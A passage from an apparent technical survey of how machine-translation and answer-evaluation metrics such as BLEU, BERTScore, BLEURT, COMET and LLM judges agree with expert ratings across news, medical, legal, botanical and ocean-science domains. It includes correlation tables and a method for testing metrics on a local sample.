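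Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured how far each metric was ahead of a baseline in the same domain. Their baseline is the average of three lexical metrics: BLEU, chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the candidate into the reference. If $\tau_d$ is the Kendall correlation with human ratings in domain $d$, a metric's lead is

$$L_d = \tau_d(\text{metric}) - \frac{\tau_d(\text{BLEU}) + \tau_d(\text{chrF}) + \tau_d(\text{TER})}{3}$$

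This method assumes that lexical metrics suit all domains equally, since they have no parameters tuned to a particular one. It also assumes that the same difference in correlation means the same difference in quality in every domain.

### The biomedical test

The biomedical texts were abstracts of academic papers, and 21 systems had translated them for a WMT competition. Non-native speakers or translation software may have written some of the original references, so Zouhar and colleagues commissioned new ones from professionals. Other linguists marked the errors in the new references and a further group of translators corrected them, so bad references are unlikely to explain the results. Linguists with medical experience then marked the errors in the systems' output, producing about 25,000 judgements in 11 language pairs.

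The table gives Kendall correlations for individual segments, and each metric's lead over the lexical average.

| Metric | WMT | Biomedical | Lead on WMT | Lead on biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.134 | 0.213 | – | – |
| chrF | 0.151 | 0.192 | – | – |
| TER | 0.140 | 0.100 | – | – |
| Lexical average | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| Prism, with reference | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
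| COMET 2021, overall ratings | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET 2021, error annotations | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
| GEMBA, an early LLM judge | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |

BERTScore kept most of its lead, and Prism, the likelihood metric, kept all of its lead. Every metric in the study that was trained on ratings lost at least 30% of its lead. BLEURT did worst, falling below BLEU and chrF to the level of TER. GEMBA also lost its lead, but its underlying model is proprietary, so nobody outside the company knows how much translation or medical text it was trained on.

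The version of COMET trained on overall ratings still had the highest correlation of any metric on the biomedical text, so someone choosing a translation metric for medical abstracts would have had good reason to pick it. But its advantage on WMT data overstates its advantage elsewhere.

The baseline is less stable than the method assumes. From WMT to biomedical text, BLEU's correlation rose by 0.079 and chrF's by 0.041, while TER's fell by 0.040. BERTScore's lead therefore shrinks from 0.082 to 0.014 if BLEU alone is the baseline, but grows from 0.076 to 0.127 if TER is. Whether BERTScore handled the shift well depends partly on the choice of baseline. BLEURT's result is clearer, because its lead fell from 0.074 to zero even against TER, whose own correlation fell.

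BLEURT's result may not apply to BLEURT-20, because Zouhar and colleagues may have used an older or smaller version. Their table lists the metric only as "BLEURT", and its correlation on WMT was no higher than BERTScore's. Those WMT ratings come from the 2022 contest, where BLEURT-20 ranked well above BERTScore.

The study has other limits. It covers only one new domain, and its WMT ratings cover only three language pairs, so the languages changed along with the subject. It also scores each sentence separately.

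### Finding the weak part

COMET turns the source, the translation and the reference into three vectors, and a small network trained on ratings predicts a score from them. In this study, COMET and BERTScore used the same encoder, XLM-RoBERTa-large, so Zouhar and colleagues could change one component at a time and see which metric improved.

The researchers first trained the encoder further on biomedical text, without any ratings. BERTScore's agreement with people improved, but COMET's did not. Prism also improved when they gave it a better translation model. Unfamiliar vocabulary therefore seems to hold back metrics that apply a fixed procedure to a language model, but it wasn't what limited COMET.

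Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to COMET's training data raised its correlation from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328, so the first thousand gave more than half of the gain. COMET's design can therefore handle biomedical text, and its weakness there came from the ratings it had learned from.

Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET in steps to test whether it starts out as a good general metric and gradually becomes too specialised. It was weaker on biomedical text from the start. Before training on any ratings, its correlation was 0.118 on WMT and 0.071 on biomedical text. After one pass through the overall ratings from WMT, the correlations rose to 0.324 and 0.282. Further training on WMT data caused no sharp drop on biomedical text. Most of COMET's ability to judge medical translations came from the WMT ratings.

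### The case that trained metrics are robust

Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, describing metrics trained on ratings as "robust to different domains". They tested metrics on news, social media, e-commerce and chat, with around 500 sentences from each. Across 201 comparisons, BLEURT-20 had an average rank of 1.91, BERTScore 3.88 and BLEU 5.31 (lower is better).

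This conflicts less with the biomedical study than it seems to. Freitag and colleagues looked at whether trained metrics ranked above the others, while Zouhar and colleagues measured how far ahead they were. On biomedical text, COMET still ranked first, but by a smaller margin.

Zouhar and colleagues also suspect that WMT's tests are too familiar, because WMT often reuses domains such as news from year to year. Their comparison of vocabularies gives this only modest support. They measured overlap as the share of the smaller vocabulary that also appears in the larger one. Biomedical text had the lowest average overlap with the four WMT domains, at 0.44. But its overlap with news was 0.36, and the overlap between e-commerce and news was 0.35, so e-commerce vocabulary should be about as new to a metric trained on news as biomedical vocabulary is. Differences in error types and severity may matter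 more than differences in vocabulary.

More recent WMT results are less favourable to trained metrics. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested metrics on longer texts, chosen for being difficult to translate, in 16 language pairs. YiSi-1, which compares embeddings much as BERTScore does, was best at scoring individual segments, followed by chrF and BERTScore. All three outranked trained metrics that had done well in recent years. Metrics based on large language models were best at ranking whole systems.

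Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level result surprising and want further analysis. Subject matter is only one possible cause, since the languages and the length and difficulty of the texts also changed. The choice of texts may also have helped chrF, because the organisers used chrF to find the half of the inputs whose translations differed most from one another, and people rated only that half.

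### Keeping the raters and systems the same

Comparisons between domains often involve different annotators, different systems or both. In the English-to-Russian part of the 2022 contest, each of the four annotators rated a single domain. If a metric agreed less with the chat ratings than with the news ratings, it might have been worse at scoring chat, or the chat annotator might have been less consistent.

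Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*. For each of three language pairs, the same annotators rated the same six translation systems on news, which is familiar to the metrics, and on two unfamiliar technical domains. The study collected 18,800 annotations, with several people rating the same translations.

Most of the metrics' apparent robustness to the new domains disappeared when the researchers took disagreement between annotators into account. Before that adjustment, the metrics' agreement with people on individual segments was as high as 0.69 and changed little in the new domains.

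A standard formula from the theory of measurement shows how that can happen. If each person's ratings contain independent random noise, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the metric's correlation with noise-free ratings and $\rho$ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same translations. Take an invented example in which annotators correlate at 0.5 on news and 0.8 on chemistry. A metric with a true correlation of 0.80 on news and 0.65 on chemistry would have observed correlations of 0.57 and 0.58. It would seem equally good in both domains, because the clearer ratings in chemistry hide its weakness there.

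Averaging several people's ratings reduces noise, and in this study it raised agreement between annotators by up to 0.11. With averaged ratings, the metrics scored between 0.78 and 0.83 on chemistry, clearly below the human annotators' 0.96. Human agreement was too high for noisy ratings to explain the gap. These figures should not be compared directly with the lower 0.69 for individual segments.

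Schmidt and colleagues support the conclusion that translation metrics perform poorly on unfamiliar technical text, and they correct the method for measuring this. They recommend comparing a metric's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other in the same domain. From the metrics' raw agreement with people alone, they would have concluded that the shift did little harm. Their main results cover metrics as a group, so these results don't show whether BERTScore performs better than BLEURT under the shift.

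### Better on news, worse on talks

Another way to avoid the problem is to keep the test set fixed and change only the metric's training. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2022) did this in *SESCORE2* with their own metric, which learns without human ratings. To create training data, they searched a large collection of news and Wikipedia text for sentences similar to a given one, then copied up to five of the differences into the original sentence as errors. For example, "I like dogs" might become "I like cats" if a similar sentence mentions cats.

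Each minor error subtracts one point and each major error subtracts five. Inserting or replacing words is a minor error if a language model, also given the sentence in another language, assigns the new words a high probability. SEScore2 learns to predict the total from the original sentence and the damaged one.

The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of SEScore2 on about 400,000 human ratings of translated news. They tested both versions on news and on TED talks, which are more informal and contain spoken hesitations. The table gives average Kendall correlations for English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translation.

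| Metric | News | TED talks | Drop | Drop as a share of the news figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEScore2 | 0.287 | 0.265 | 0.022 | 8% |
| SEScore2 with news ratings | 0.312 | 0.229 | 0.083 | 27% |
| BLEURT | 0.305 | 0.243 | 0.062 | 20% |
| BERTScore | 0.232 | 0.194 | 0.038 | 16% |
| BARTScore | 0.140 | 0.111 | 0.029 | 21% |
| BLEU | 0.130 | 0.103 | 0.027 | 21% |

Additional training on news ratings raised SEScore2's correlation with human ratings by 0.025 on news and lowered it by 0.036 on the talks. Both versions scored the same translations of the talks and were compared with the same human ratings, so the additional training must have caused the drop. This is the clearest evidence that learning from one domain's ratings can make a metric worse in another. The effect is moderate, at about two more wrongly ordered pairs in every hundred.

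WMT ratings had improved COMET on biomedical text, but COMET had almost no ability to judge translations before it was trained on them. SEScore2 was already a good metric, and training on the news ratings replaced some of what it had learned.

The other rows are harder to interpret. Xu, Qian and colleagues point out that BLEURT and COMET had the largest drops and attribute this to their training on news ratings. BLEURT did lose more than twice as much correlation as BLEU in absolute terms, but both lost about a fifth of their starting values. Talks may be harder for any metric to rank, in which case a metric that starts with a higher correlation could lose more in absolute terms. The biomedical result for BLEURT isn't ambiguous in this way, because BLEU's correlation rose there while BLEURT's fell.

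### BLEURT outside translation

Sellam and colleagues expected shifts like these when they designed BLEURT. They imitated quality drift with artificial datasets based on the 2017 WMT ratings, and they also tested BLEURT on three data-to-text tasks from the WebNLG competition. They report that the Wikipedia stage of training was critical to BLEURT's robustness when ratings were scarce, skewed or from another domain. The WebNLG tests mainly measured how easily BLEURT adapts, since they could also train it on ratings of data-to-text output.

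*SESCORE2* includes a test without such ratings. Its version of BLEURT was trained only on translation ratings made between 2015 and 2019, which matches BLEURT-20. These are that version's Kendall correlations on translation and two other tasks.

| Task | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-to-English translation | 0.134 | 0.248 | 0.208 | 0.291 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.068 | 0.205 | 0.047 | 0.266 |
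| Data-to-text (WebNLG 2020) | 0.084 | 0.154 | 0.113 | 0.168 |
| Dialogue (BAGEL) | 0.109 | 0.171 | 0.203 | 0.229 |

BLEURT was the best of the four on every task. Its lead over BERTScore was 0.043 and 0.061 on translation, 0.058 on dialogue, and 0.014 on data-to-text. The dialogue test has only 202 outputs, each a single utterance that a system produced to convey given information. Still, these results show that a metric trained on ratings of translations can remain useful for a different task. They also make it more likely that BLEURT's collapse on biomedical text was partly due to the version used.

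Whether a rating-trained metric loses its advantage therefore seems to depend on the metric and the shift. The evidence doesn't show that such metrics always fail outside their training domain, or that BERTScore is always safer.

### Accuracy in one setting at a time

All of these tests need human ratings, which are often missing in a new domain. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* describes a cheaper check that uses deliberate errors instead. It applies the detection test described earlier to each setting separately. For a set of inputs $X$ from one setting, a metric's local accuracy is

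$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \frac{1}{|Q_x|} \sum_{(y,\, y') \in Q_x} \mathbb{1}\big[S(x,y) > S(x,y')\big]$$

where $Q_x$ contains the pairs of original and damaged outputs for input $x$, and the term at the end is 1 if the metric $S$ gives the original the higher score and 0 otherwise.

An average over several settings can hide a serious weakness in one of them. In an invented example from the paper, one metric has an accuracy of 0.9 in two settings and 0.3 in a third, while another has 0.7 in all three. Both average 0.7, but the first would usually be wrong in the third setting.

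In real translation data, each metric's accuracy varied significantly with the system that produced the translations. The metrics' ranking changed too, so the best metric for one system's output was not always the best for another's. In speech recognition, accuracies also varied, but the ranking stayed much the same. Deviyani and Diaz, who ran the study, suggest the difference arises because a recording usually has one correct transcript, while a sentence can have many good translations. Long answers can vary even more than translations, so the ranking may well be unstable for them too.

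The settings in this study were mostly different systems and levels of quality, so only the method carries over directly to subjects such as law or chemistry. Comparing accuracies between settings can also mislead. For translations, accuracy rose almost steadily with the quality of the undamaged translation, because damage is harder to detect in a text that is already poor. A metric could therefore seem worse at chemistry only because the chemistry answers were worse. Comparing several metrics on the same chemistry answers avoids this problem.

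### From translated sentences to long answers

Most of this evidence comes from translated sentences, and the rest comes from other short texts. The causes should also apply to long answers, because the metrics themselves don't change. BERTScore uses the same encoder for long answers as for translations, and BLEURT applies what it learned from the same ratings. But the effect may be much larger or smaller.

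Every long answer is already outside BLEURT's training domain. Training on ratings of news gave BLEURT an advantage on news that it can lose on medical abstracts. But it was seldom much better than chance on long answers, so its performance has much less room to fall between answers about history and answers about chemistry. A small drop between two such subjects would therefore be weak evidence that BLEURT is robust.

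The closest biomedical evidence for BARTScore with a reference comes from Prism, another likelihood metric, which kept its full lead. But Prism relies on a model built to translate or paraphrase, and a long answer is rarely a paraphrase of its reference. Prism's result may therefore not carry over to long answers, even if the model handles medical vocabulary well.

The lexical baseline that Zouhar and colleagues used is also less suitable for long answers. Xian, Fan and colleagues found that ROUGE-L tracked human ratings much better on factoid questions than on open-ended ones. If one subject has more factoid questions than another, the baseline will shift between them, and a metric's lead over it becomes hard to interpret.

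Agreement between experts is a better basis for comparison, but keeping the annotators the same is harder than in translation, where one translator can rate both news and chemistry. Few people are qualified to judge answers in both chemistry and law. Instead, at least two experts per field can judge every pair, with the same systems answering and the same instructions for writing references in every field. Researchers can then compare the metric's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other in each field. This matters because agreement between experts varied a lot across fields in the study by Xu, Song and colleagues.

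Such a test also needs many more answers than that study had. With $n$ pairs in each of two fields and an accuracy of about $p$ in both, the 95% margin for the difference between them is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The study had 20 pairs per field. At an accuracy of 0.58, the margin of error on the difference between two fields is about 0.31, so a metric could be far less accurate in law than in biology without a detectable difference in the results. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 750 pairs per field. With two experts per pair at $3.25 per judgement, each field would cost nearly $4,900.

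## How the metrics do on medical, legal and scientific answers

Existing studies of specialist answers are designed differently. Most cover a single field and compare metric scores with ratings by doctors, lawyers or scientists. They show how far a score can be trusted in that field, but usually not whether it would be more trustworthy in another field.

### Doctors' ratings of medical answers

Yim and colleagues scored experts' answers against one another and also compared metrics with human ratings on six sets of medical answers. Three of the sets are in English. Two practising dermatologists rated the answers about skin conditions in one set, and two doctors in surgery and emergency medicine rated the answers about wounds in another. The third, LiveQA, has health questions that the public sent to the US National Institutes of Health, with answers and ratings from a 2017 competition.

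The table gives the average of the Kendall, Pearson and Spearman correlations with the ratings. BERTScore and BLEURT-20 use the highest score across the references. DeltaBLEU is a variant of BLEU for tasks with many good answers.

| Metric | Dermatology, English | Consumer health, English | Wound care, English | Dermatology, Chinese | Doctor dialogues, Chinese | Wound care, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
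| BLEURT-20 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| DeltaBLEU | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

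In English, the LLM judges are the most consistent. BLEURT nearly matches GPT-4o on dermatology and BERTScore matches it on consumer health, but both fall well behind on wound care. ROUGE-L never exceeds 0.20.

BLEURT's 0.08 on consumer health is too low to be chance. With 233 answers, its Pearson correlation has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.21, compared with 0.28 to 0.49 for BERTScore. The cause is less clear, because all three sets are medical. One dermatology reference is just "Consider plantar wart", while a LiveQA reference about ear wax has about 140 words. BLEURT was trained on single sentences, so the longer texts may be part of the cause. The LiveQA answers also come from systems built in 2017, and the raters used a different scale.

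The older metrics are competitive with the judges on two of the Chinese sets. BERTScore beats both judges on the doctor dialogues. On dermatology, ROUGE-2 equals GPT-4o, but ROUGE-L reaches only 0.12 on the same answers, so testing only one version of ROUGE could have led to the wrong conclusion about it.

Yim and colleagues think the older metrics did well because the Chinese answers are shorter. The way the answers were rated may also explain it. The English raters judged overall quality and could disagree with the references. The Chinese rater judged whether an answer was factually consistent with the references, which is much closer to what a reference-based metric measures. The Chinese ratings also come from one person, who had been to medical school but had no residency training and wasn't practising. Neither explanation is complete, since BERTScore reached only 0.12 on wound care with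 the same rater and the same kind of rating.

### How a tie rule distorts pairwise accuracy

The study also reports pairwise accuracy, by which BERTScore looks far worse. On LiveQA, BERTScore's accuracy is 0.29 and GPT-4o's is 0.65, although their correlations with the ratings are almost the same.

Most of this gap probably comes from the rule for ties. Yim and colleagues sorted each pair of answers into win, loss or tie, and for numerical metrics they counted any difference below 0.05 as a tie. BERTScore's values lie so close together that many real differences count as ties under this rule. The judges could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, so any two different scores are at least 0.5 apart.

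Suppose people call 30% of pairs ties, and a metric scores the better answer exactly 0.03 higher in every other pair. The rule counts every pair as a tie, so the metric's accuracy is 0.30, even though it correctly ordered every pair where people had a preference.

The distortion varies between datasets because it depends on how often people judge two answers equal. On English dermatology, accuracy is 0.57 for BERTScore and 0.58 for GPT-4o. On Chinese dermatology, where their correlations are again almost equal, accuracy is 0.26 for BERTScore and 0.54 for GPT-4o. A fairer rule would set each metric's threshold according to the spread of its scores. Until someone recomputes the accuracies that way, the correlations are the better guide.

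### Ranking whole medical systems

BERTScore does better when the task is to rank systems. For *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) collected answers from 28 systems to 100 patients' questions about their time in hospital. Three medical students judged whether each of the 2,800 answers addressed the question, used the patient's clinical notes and used general medical knowledge. The researchers ranked the systems by these judgements and by each metric.

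With references written by clinicians, BERTScore's ranking of the systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.56 with the students' ranking on whether the answers addressed the question. Ignoring ties, it put about 78% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the students did. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.44, which corresponds to about 72% of the pairs.

The result depended heavily on the reference. The researchers also tried one that took less work to make, joining the patient's question to the relevant sentences from the notes. With this reference, BERTScore's correlation became negative and BLEU's was −0.39. But BLEU scores against the same reference correlated positively, at 0.31 to 0.44, with the students' judgments of whether an answer used the notes. An answer copied from the notes resembles them closely and uses the evidence, but it may not answer the patient's question.

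These results support using BERTScore with clinicians' references for a first ranking of many systems, but the systems differed a lot in quality, which makes ranking easier. When asked whether each answer addressed the question, the students labelled 45.5% "yes", 31.4% "partially" and 23.1% "no". Human judgement was still much more reliable. A ranking based on one student label per answer correlated at 0.96 with the ranking based on all three, although that figure is somewhat inflated because the single label was one of the three.

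### A nearly flat score on Colombian law

BERTScore can vary very little between good and bad systems on legal answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,042 questions from ten areas of law. Of these, 737 required a written answer, and legal specialists had reviewed the reference for each. Most of the written questions needed a short answer about a rule or a ruling, and 55 needed a full legal analysis. The models' answers averaged 91 words for the short-answer questions and 308 for the full analyses.

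Manrique and colleagues measured quality mainly by answer correctness from RAGAS, a software package in which an LLM judge checks an answer's facts against the reference. They averaged the scores of two judges. The models' averages ranged from 0.309 to 0.451, while their BERTScores ranged only from 0.699 to 0.717.

| Model | BERTScore | Judged correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.717 | 0.451 |
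| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.712 | 0.447 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.714 | 0.428 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.712 | 0.408 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.708 | 0.389 |
| GLM 4.6 | 0.711 | 0.387 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 0.709 | 0.364 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.707 | 0.359 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.703 | 0.354 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.699 | 0.352 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.712 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.712 | 0.340 |
| Nemotron 49B | 0.704 | 0.330 |
| Command R | 0.705 | 0.329 |
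| Nova Lite 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.309 |

The Spearman correlation between the models' BERTScores and the judges' scores is 0.68, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that BERTScore does little to tell the models apart. Of the 105 pairs of models, BERTScore puts 78 in the same order as the judges and 21 in the opposite order, and 6 are tied. Twelve of the reversals involve one of the two Qwen models, which BERTScore ranks near the top and the judges rank near the bottom.

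A score with such a small range can still rank systems because each average covers 737 answers. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented figure), the standard error of an average would be $0.05/\sqrt{737}$, or about 0.002. The gap between the best and worst models is nine times that, but neighbours in the ranking are often only 0.001 apart, so their order is unreliable.

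The correlation of 0.68 is also less impressive than it sounds. With only 15 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. A quarter of the RAGAS score is a measure of embedding similarity, which could inflate the agreement between the two columns. Two measures that don't compare the answers with references also ranked the models at least as well. The models' average answer length had a correlation of 0.78 with judged correctness, and their accuracy on the benchmark's 305 multiple-choice questions had one of 0.94.

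### Checking the legal judge against experts

All of these comparisons use the RAGAS score as the truth, so they depend on its reliability. Manrique and colleagues tested it with a second judge and then had people check that judge's work.

The second judge, GPT-5.4, scored answers to 350 of the questions. It first split each reference into separate ideas and marked the essential ones, so that it judged every model against the same list. For each answer, it then recorded which ideas the answer covered or contradicted, checked whether each cited law supported the claim, and gave a grade from 1 to 5. Its ranking of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the RAGAS ranking, but the correlation on individual answers was only 0.56.

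A legal expert and two students then graded 323 of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name.

| Comparison | Judge | Legal team |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade out of 5 | 2.32 | 2.85 |
| Answers useful to a practising lawyer | 8.8% | 41.8% |

The judge and the team were within one point of each other on 83% of the answers, and their rankings of the models correlated at 0.88. They also agreed 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. The judge is reasonable for comparing models, but it badly underestimates how many answers a lawyer could use. On average, it was stricter with GPT-5.4's answers than with the other models', so it didn't favour its own answers.

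This is more checking than most benchmarks get, but it covers only about 21 answers per model, and the paper doesn't report how closely independent experts agreed with each other. The team's grades also validate only the judge, because nobody compared BERTScore with the experts directly.

### Questions about contracts

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) directly compares metric scores with lawyers' grades. The questions asked about the contents of contracts, such as when a customer must pay. One set came from the files of Robin AI, a legal technology company where most of the researchers worked, and the other from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. The table gives Pearson correlations with the lawyers' grades.

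| Method | Correctness, company data | Correctness, LegalBench | Relevance, company data | Relevance, LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| BARTScore | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Ready-made LLM judge for correctness | 0.08 | 0.02 | – | – |
| LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

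LeMAJ is the researchers' own method. An LLM splits an answer into single points, marks each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant by checking it against the contract, and lists important points that are missing. It did best in every column without using a reference. The ready-made judge from the DeepEval package also used no reference, but it did no better than counting words, so replacing a metric with an LLM isn't enough to improve scoring.

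These are some of the few results for BARTScore with a reference on question answering, and they give no reason to prefer it. The LegalBench set has 170 answers, so each small correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.15, and the four reference-based metrics are practically indistinguishable there.

Another reason the correctness figures are fragile is that typically more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so a few wrong ones determine the correlation. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are wrong, and a method flags some of them without flagging any correct answers. If it flags two of the wrong answers, the correlation is 0.62, and flagging a third raises it to 0.77.

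Enguehard and colleagues knew of this problem and added 20 deliberately wrong or partly wrong answers to the LegalBench set. LeMAJ's correlation was 0.70 there and 0.26 on the company's data, which may mean that these errors were easier to spot than natural ones. After rounding, LeMAJ gave the same grade as the lawyers for 88% of the LegalBench answers. But at most 150 of the 170 answers were fully correct, so a method that called every answer correct could also have scored up to 88%.

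The lawyers often disagreed with each other. Two of them gave the same grade for correctness on 77% of the LegalBench answers, and for relevance on only 53%.

### Answers about plants and oceans

Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BLEU*, studied a French system that answers questions about plant descriptions. A biodiversity expert rated 100 of its answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, relevance, fluency and use of botanical terms.

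| Metric | Pearson correlation with accuracy | With relevance |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.42 |

BERTScore had a correlation of 0.30 and ROUGE-L 0.26. No metric exceeded 0.20 for fluency or 0.11 for terminology. Nainia and colleagues conclude that the metrics can't measure the correct use of specialist language.

The ratings are too uniform to establish that. They averaged 4.78 out of 5 for terminology and 4.74 for accuracy, so most answers must have received top marks, leaving few differences for a metric to detect. The study also used only one rater, and with 100 answers, each correlation has a margin of error of up to 0.2.

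The paper warns that high scores can hide factual errors, but none of its three worked examples shows this, since the expert gave all three answers full marks for accuracy. The first example shows the opposite problem, a good answer with low scores. The question is what colour the hairs under the leaflets are, and the reference is "The hairs are white". The system answered that semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs cover the underside, and got a BLEU score of 1.7 and a ROUGE-L score of 22 out of 100.

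Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, found even weaker agreement on Portuguese questions about oceans and climate. Four language models each answered 50 questions, using one sentence per answer, and three native speakers rated every answer. Spearman correlations with the speakers' correctness ratings were 0.04 for ROUGE-L, −0.04 for BLEU and 0.03 for BERTScore. GPT-4o, judging without a reference, reached only 0.15 for correctness but 0.38 for completeness.

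The rankings of the four models show one cause. GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE-1 score and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, had the lowest, but human raters ranked Sabiá-3 first for completeness and GPT-4o last. Sabiá-3 tended to write longer answers than the prompt allowed, which raters liked but which lowered its ROUGE scores. As in the botanical study, the ratings were high, with average correctness between 4.46 and 4.74 for the four models. The raters weren't ocean scientists either, so they could check an answer against the supporting text but might have missed subtler scientific mistakes.

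### When one number decides the answer

The botanical example also shows that a false answer can outscore a correct one, as Candidate A did on the bread question. The same description mentions red hairs on another part of the plant, so "The hairs are red" would be a plausible mistake. It shares three of the reference's four words and would get a ROUGE-L score of 75, more than three times the correct answer's score.

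Legal answers also often depend on a single number. One question in the Colombian benchmark asks which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator, and the reference answer is "Article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022". Two possible answers, in English, show the effect.

| Answer | Correct | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 of Law 2220 of 2022 | No | 0.86 |
| Conciliators must meet the requirements in Article 28 | Yes | 0.27 |

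In a longer answer, a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg would barely lower ROUGE or BERTScore, because both average over all the words. The wrong species name in a paragraph about the species' habitat would have about as little effect. A metric penalizes such errors heavily only when the reference contains little else. For example, if the reference is just a judge's name, an answer with a different name shares no words with it.

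Errors of this kind are common in real answers. Manrique and colleagues had their second judge check 5,140 numbered citations of laws and rulings, and 45.2% pointed to a real law or ruling that didn't support the claim. Of the ten written questions the models answered worst, four asked for an article number and three for the name of a judge. The paper doesn't report BERTScore for individual questions, so the small effect of these errors on the score is inferred from the averaging, and nobody has measured it on these answers.

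In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), radiologists counted the omissions and wrong statements in each report on a cone-beam CT scan. BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated more strongly with omissions (−0.45 to −0.48) than with wrong statements (−0.32 to −0.36). One would expect this difference if leaving out a finding removes a whole sentence while getting it wrong changes a word or two.

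### The missing baseline

Most of these studies report weak agreement between metrics and specialists. But none includes a matched set of everyday questions, so they can't show that the new domain lowered agreement.

A baseline borrowed from another study can't show whether BERTScore does worse on medical answers, because the result depends on which baseline is chosen. BERTScore's Spearman correlations on the three English medical sets were 0.37, 0.48 and 0.22. Xian, Fan and colleagues found a higher correlation on factoid questions and a negative one on open-ended questions, so the medical results look like a decline from the first and an improvement on the second. The medical sets also differ from one another as much as one might expect two domains to.

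Uniformly good answers can imitate a fall too. Suppose a metric has a correlation of $r$ with human ratings on a varied set of answers. On a set where the ratings spread only $k$ times as widely, a standard formula for restricted range gives

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

if the metric's relation to quality stays the same. With $r = 0.60$ and $k = 0.5$, the correlation drops to 0.35 although the metric is no worse. The contract, botany and ocean studies all have ratings bunched near the top, so some of their low correlations may have this cause.

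It is unclear whether BLEU and ROUGE do better or worse on specialist answers. Junqueira and Moreira point out that specialist vocabulary could help lexical metrics, because a technical term often has no good synonym and two correct answers are therefore more likely to share it. The correlations they found were near zero, but they had no everyday questions for comparison, so they can't show whether the vocabulary helped.

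The Colombian benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison between subjects, since the same models answered questions in ten areas of law under the same procedure. Judged correctness ranged from 0.31 in administrative law to 0.45 in markets law. Manrique and colleagues don't report BERTScore by area, but calculating it for the existing answers in each area would show whether its agreement with the judges varies.

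## Adapting or replacing a metric in a new domain

A team can test whether BERTScore or BLEURT works on its own answers about tax law or chemistry by asking experts to compare a few hundred pairs of those answers and checking how often each metric gives the higher score to the answer the experts prefer. Published results can't replace this test because they don't cover the team's own answers.

### Testing metrics on a local sample

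1. Collect questions that users really ask, and two answers to each from the systems under comparison.
2. Have experts choose the better answer without knowing which system wrote it. Two experts should judge at least some of the same pairs, so that their agreement can serve as a yardstick.
3. Fix each metric's settings, score all the answers, and record their lengths.
4. Calculate each metric's pairwise accuracy with its interval, and do the same for always choosing the longer or the shorter answer.
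5. Keep the metric, repair it or replace it.

The interval formula used earlier for expert preferences gives the number of pairs to collect. These figures assume an accuracy of 0.60, and the cost assumes that two experts judge each pair at $3.25 per judgement, the rate Xu, Song and colleagues paid.

| Pairs | Margin | 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.70 | $650 |
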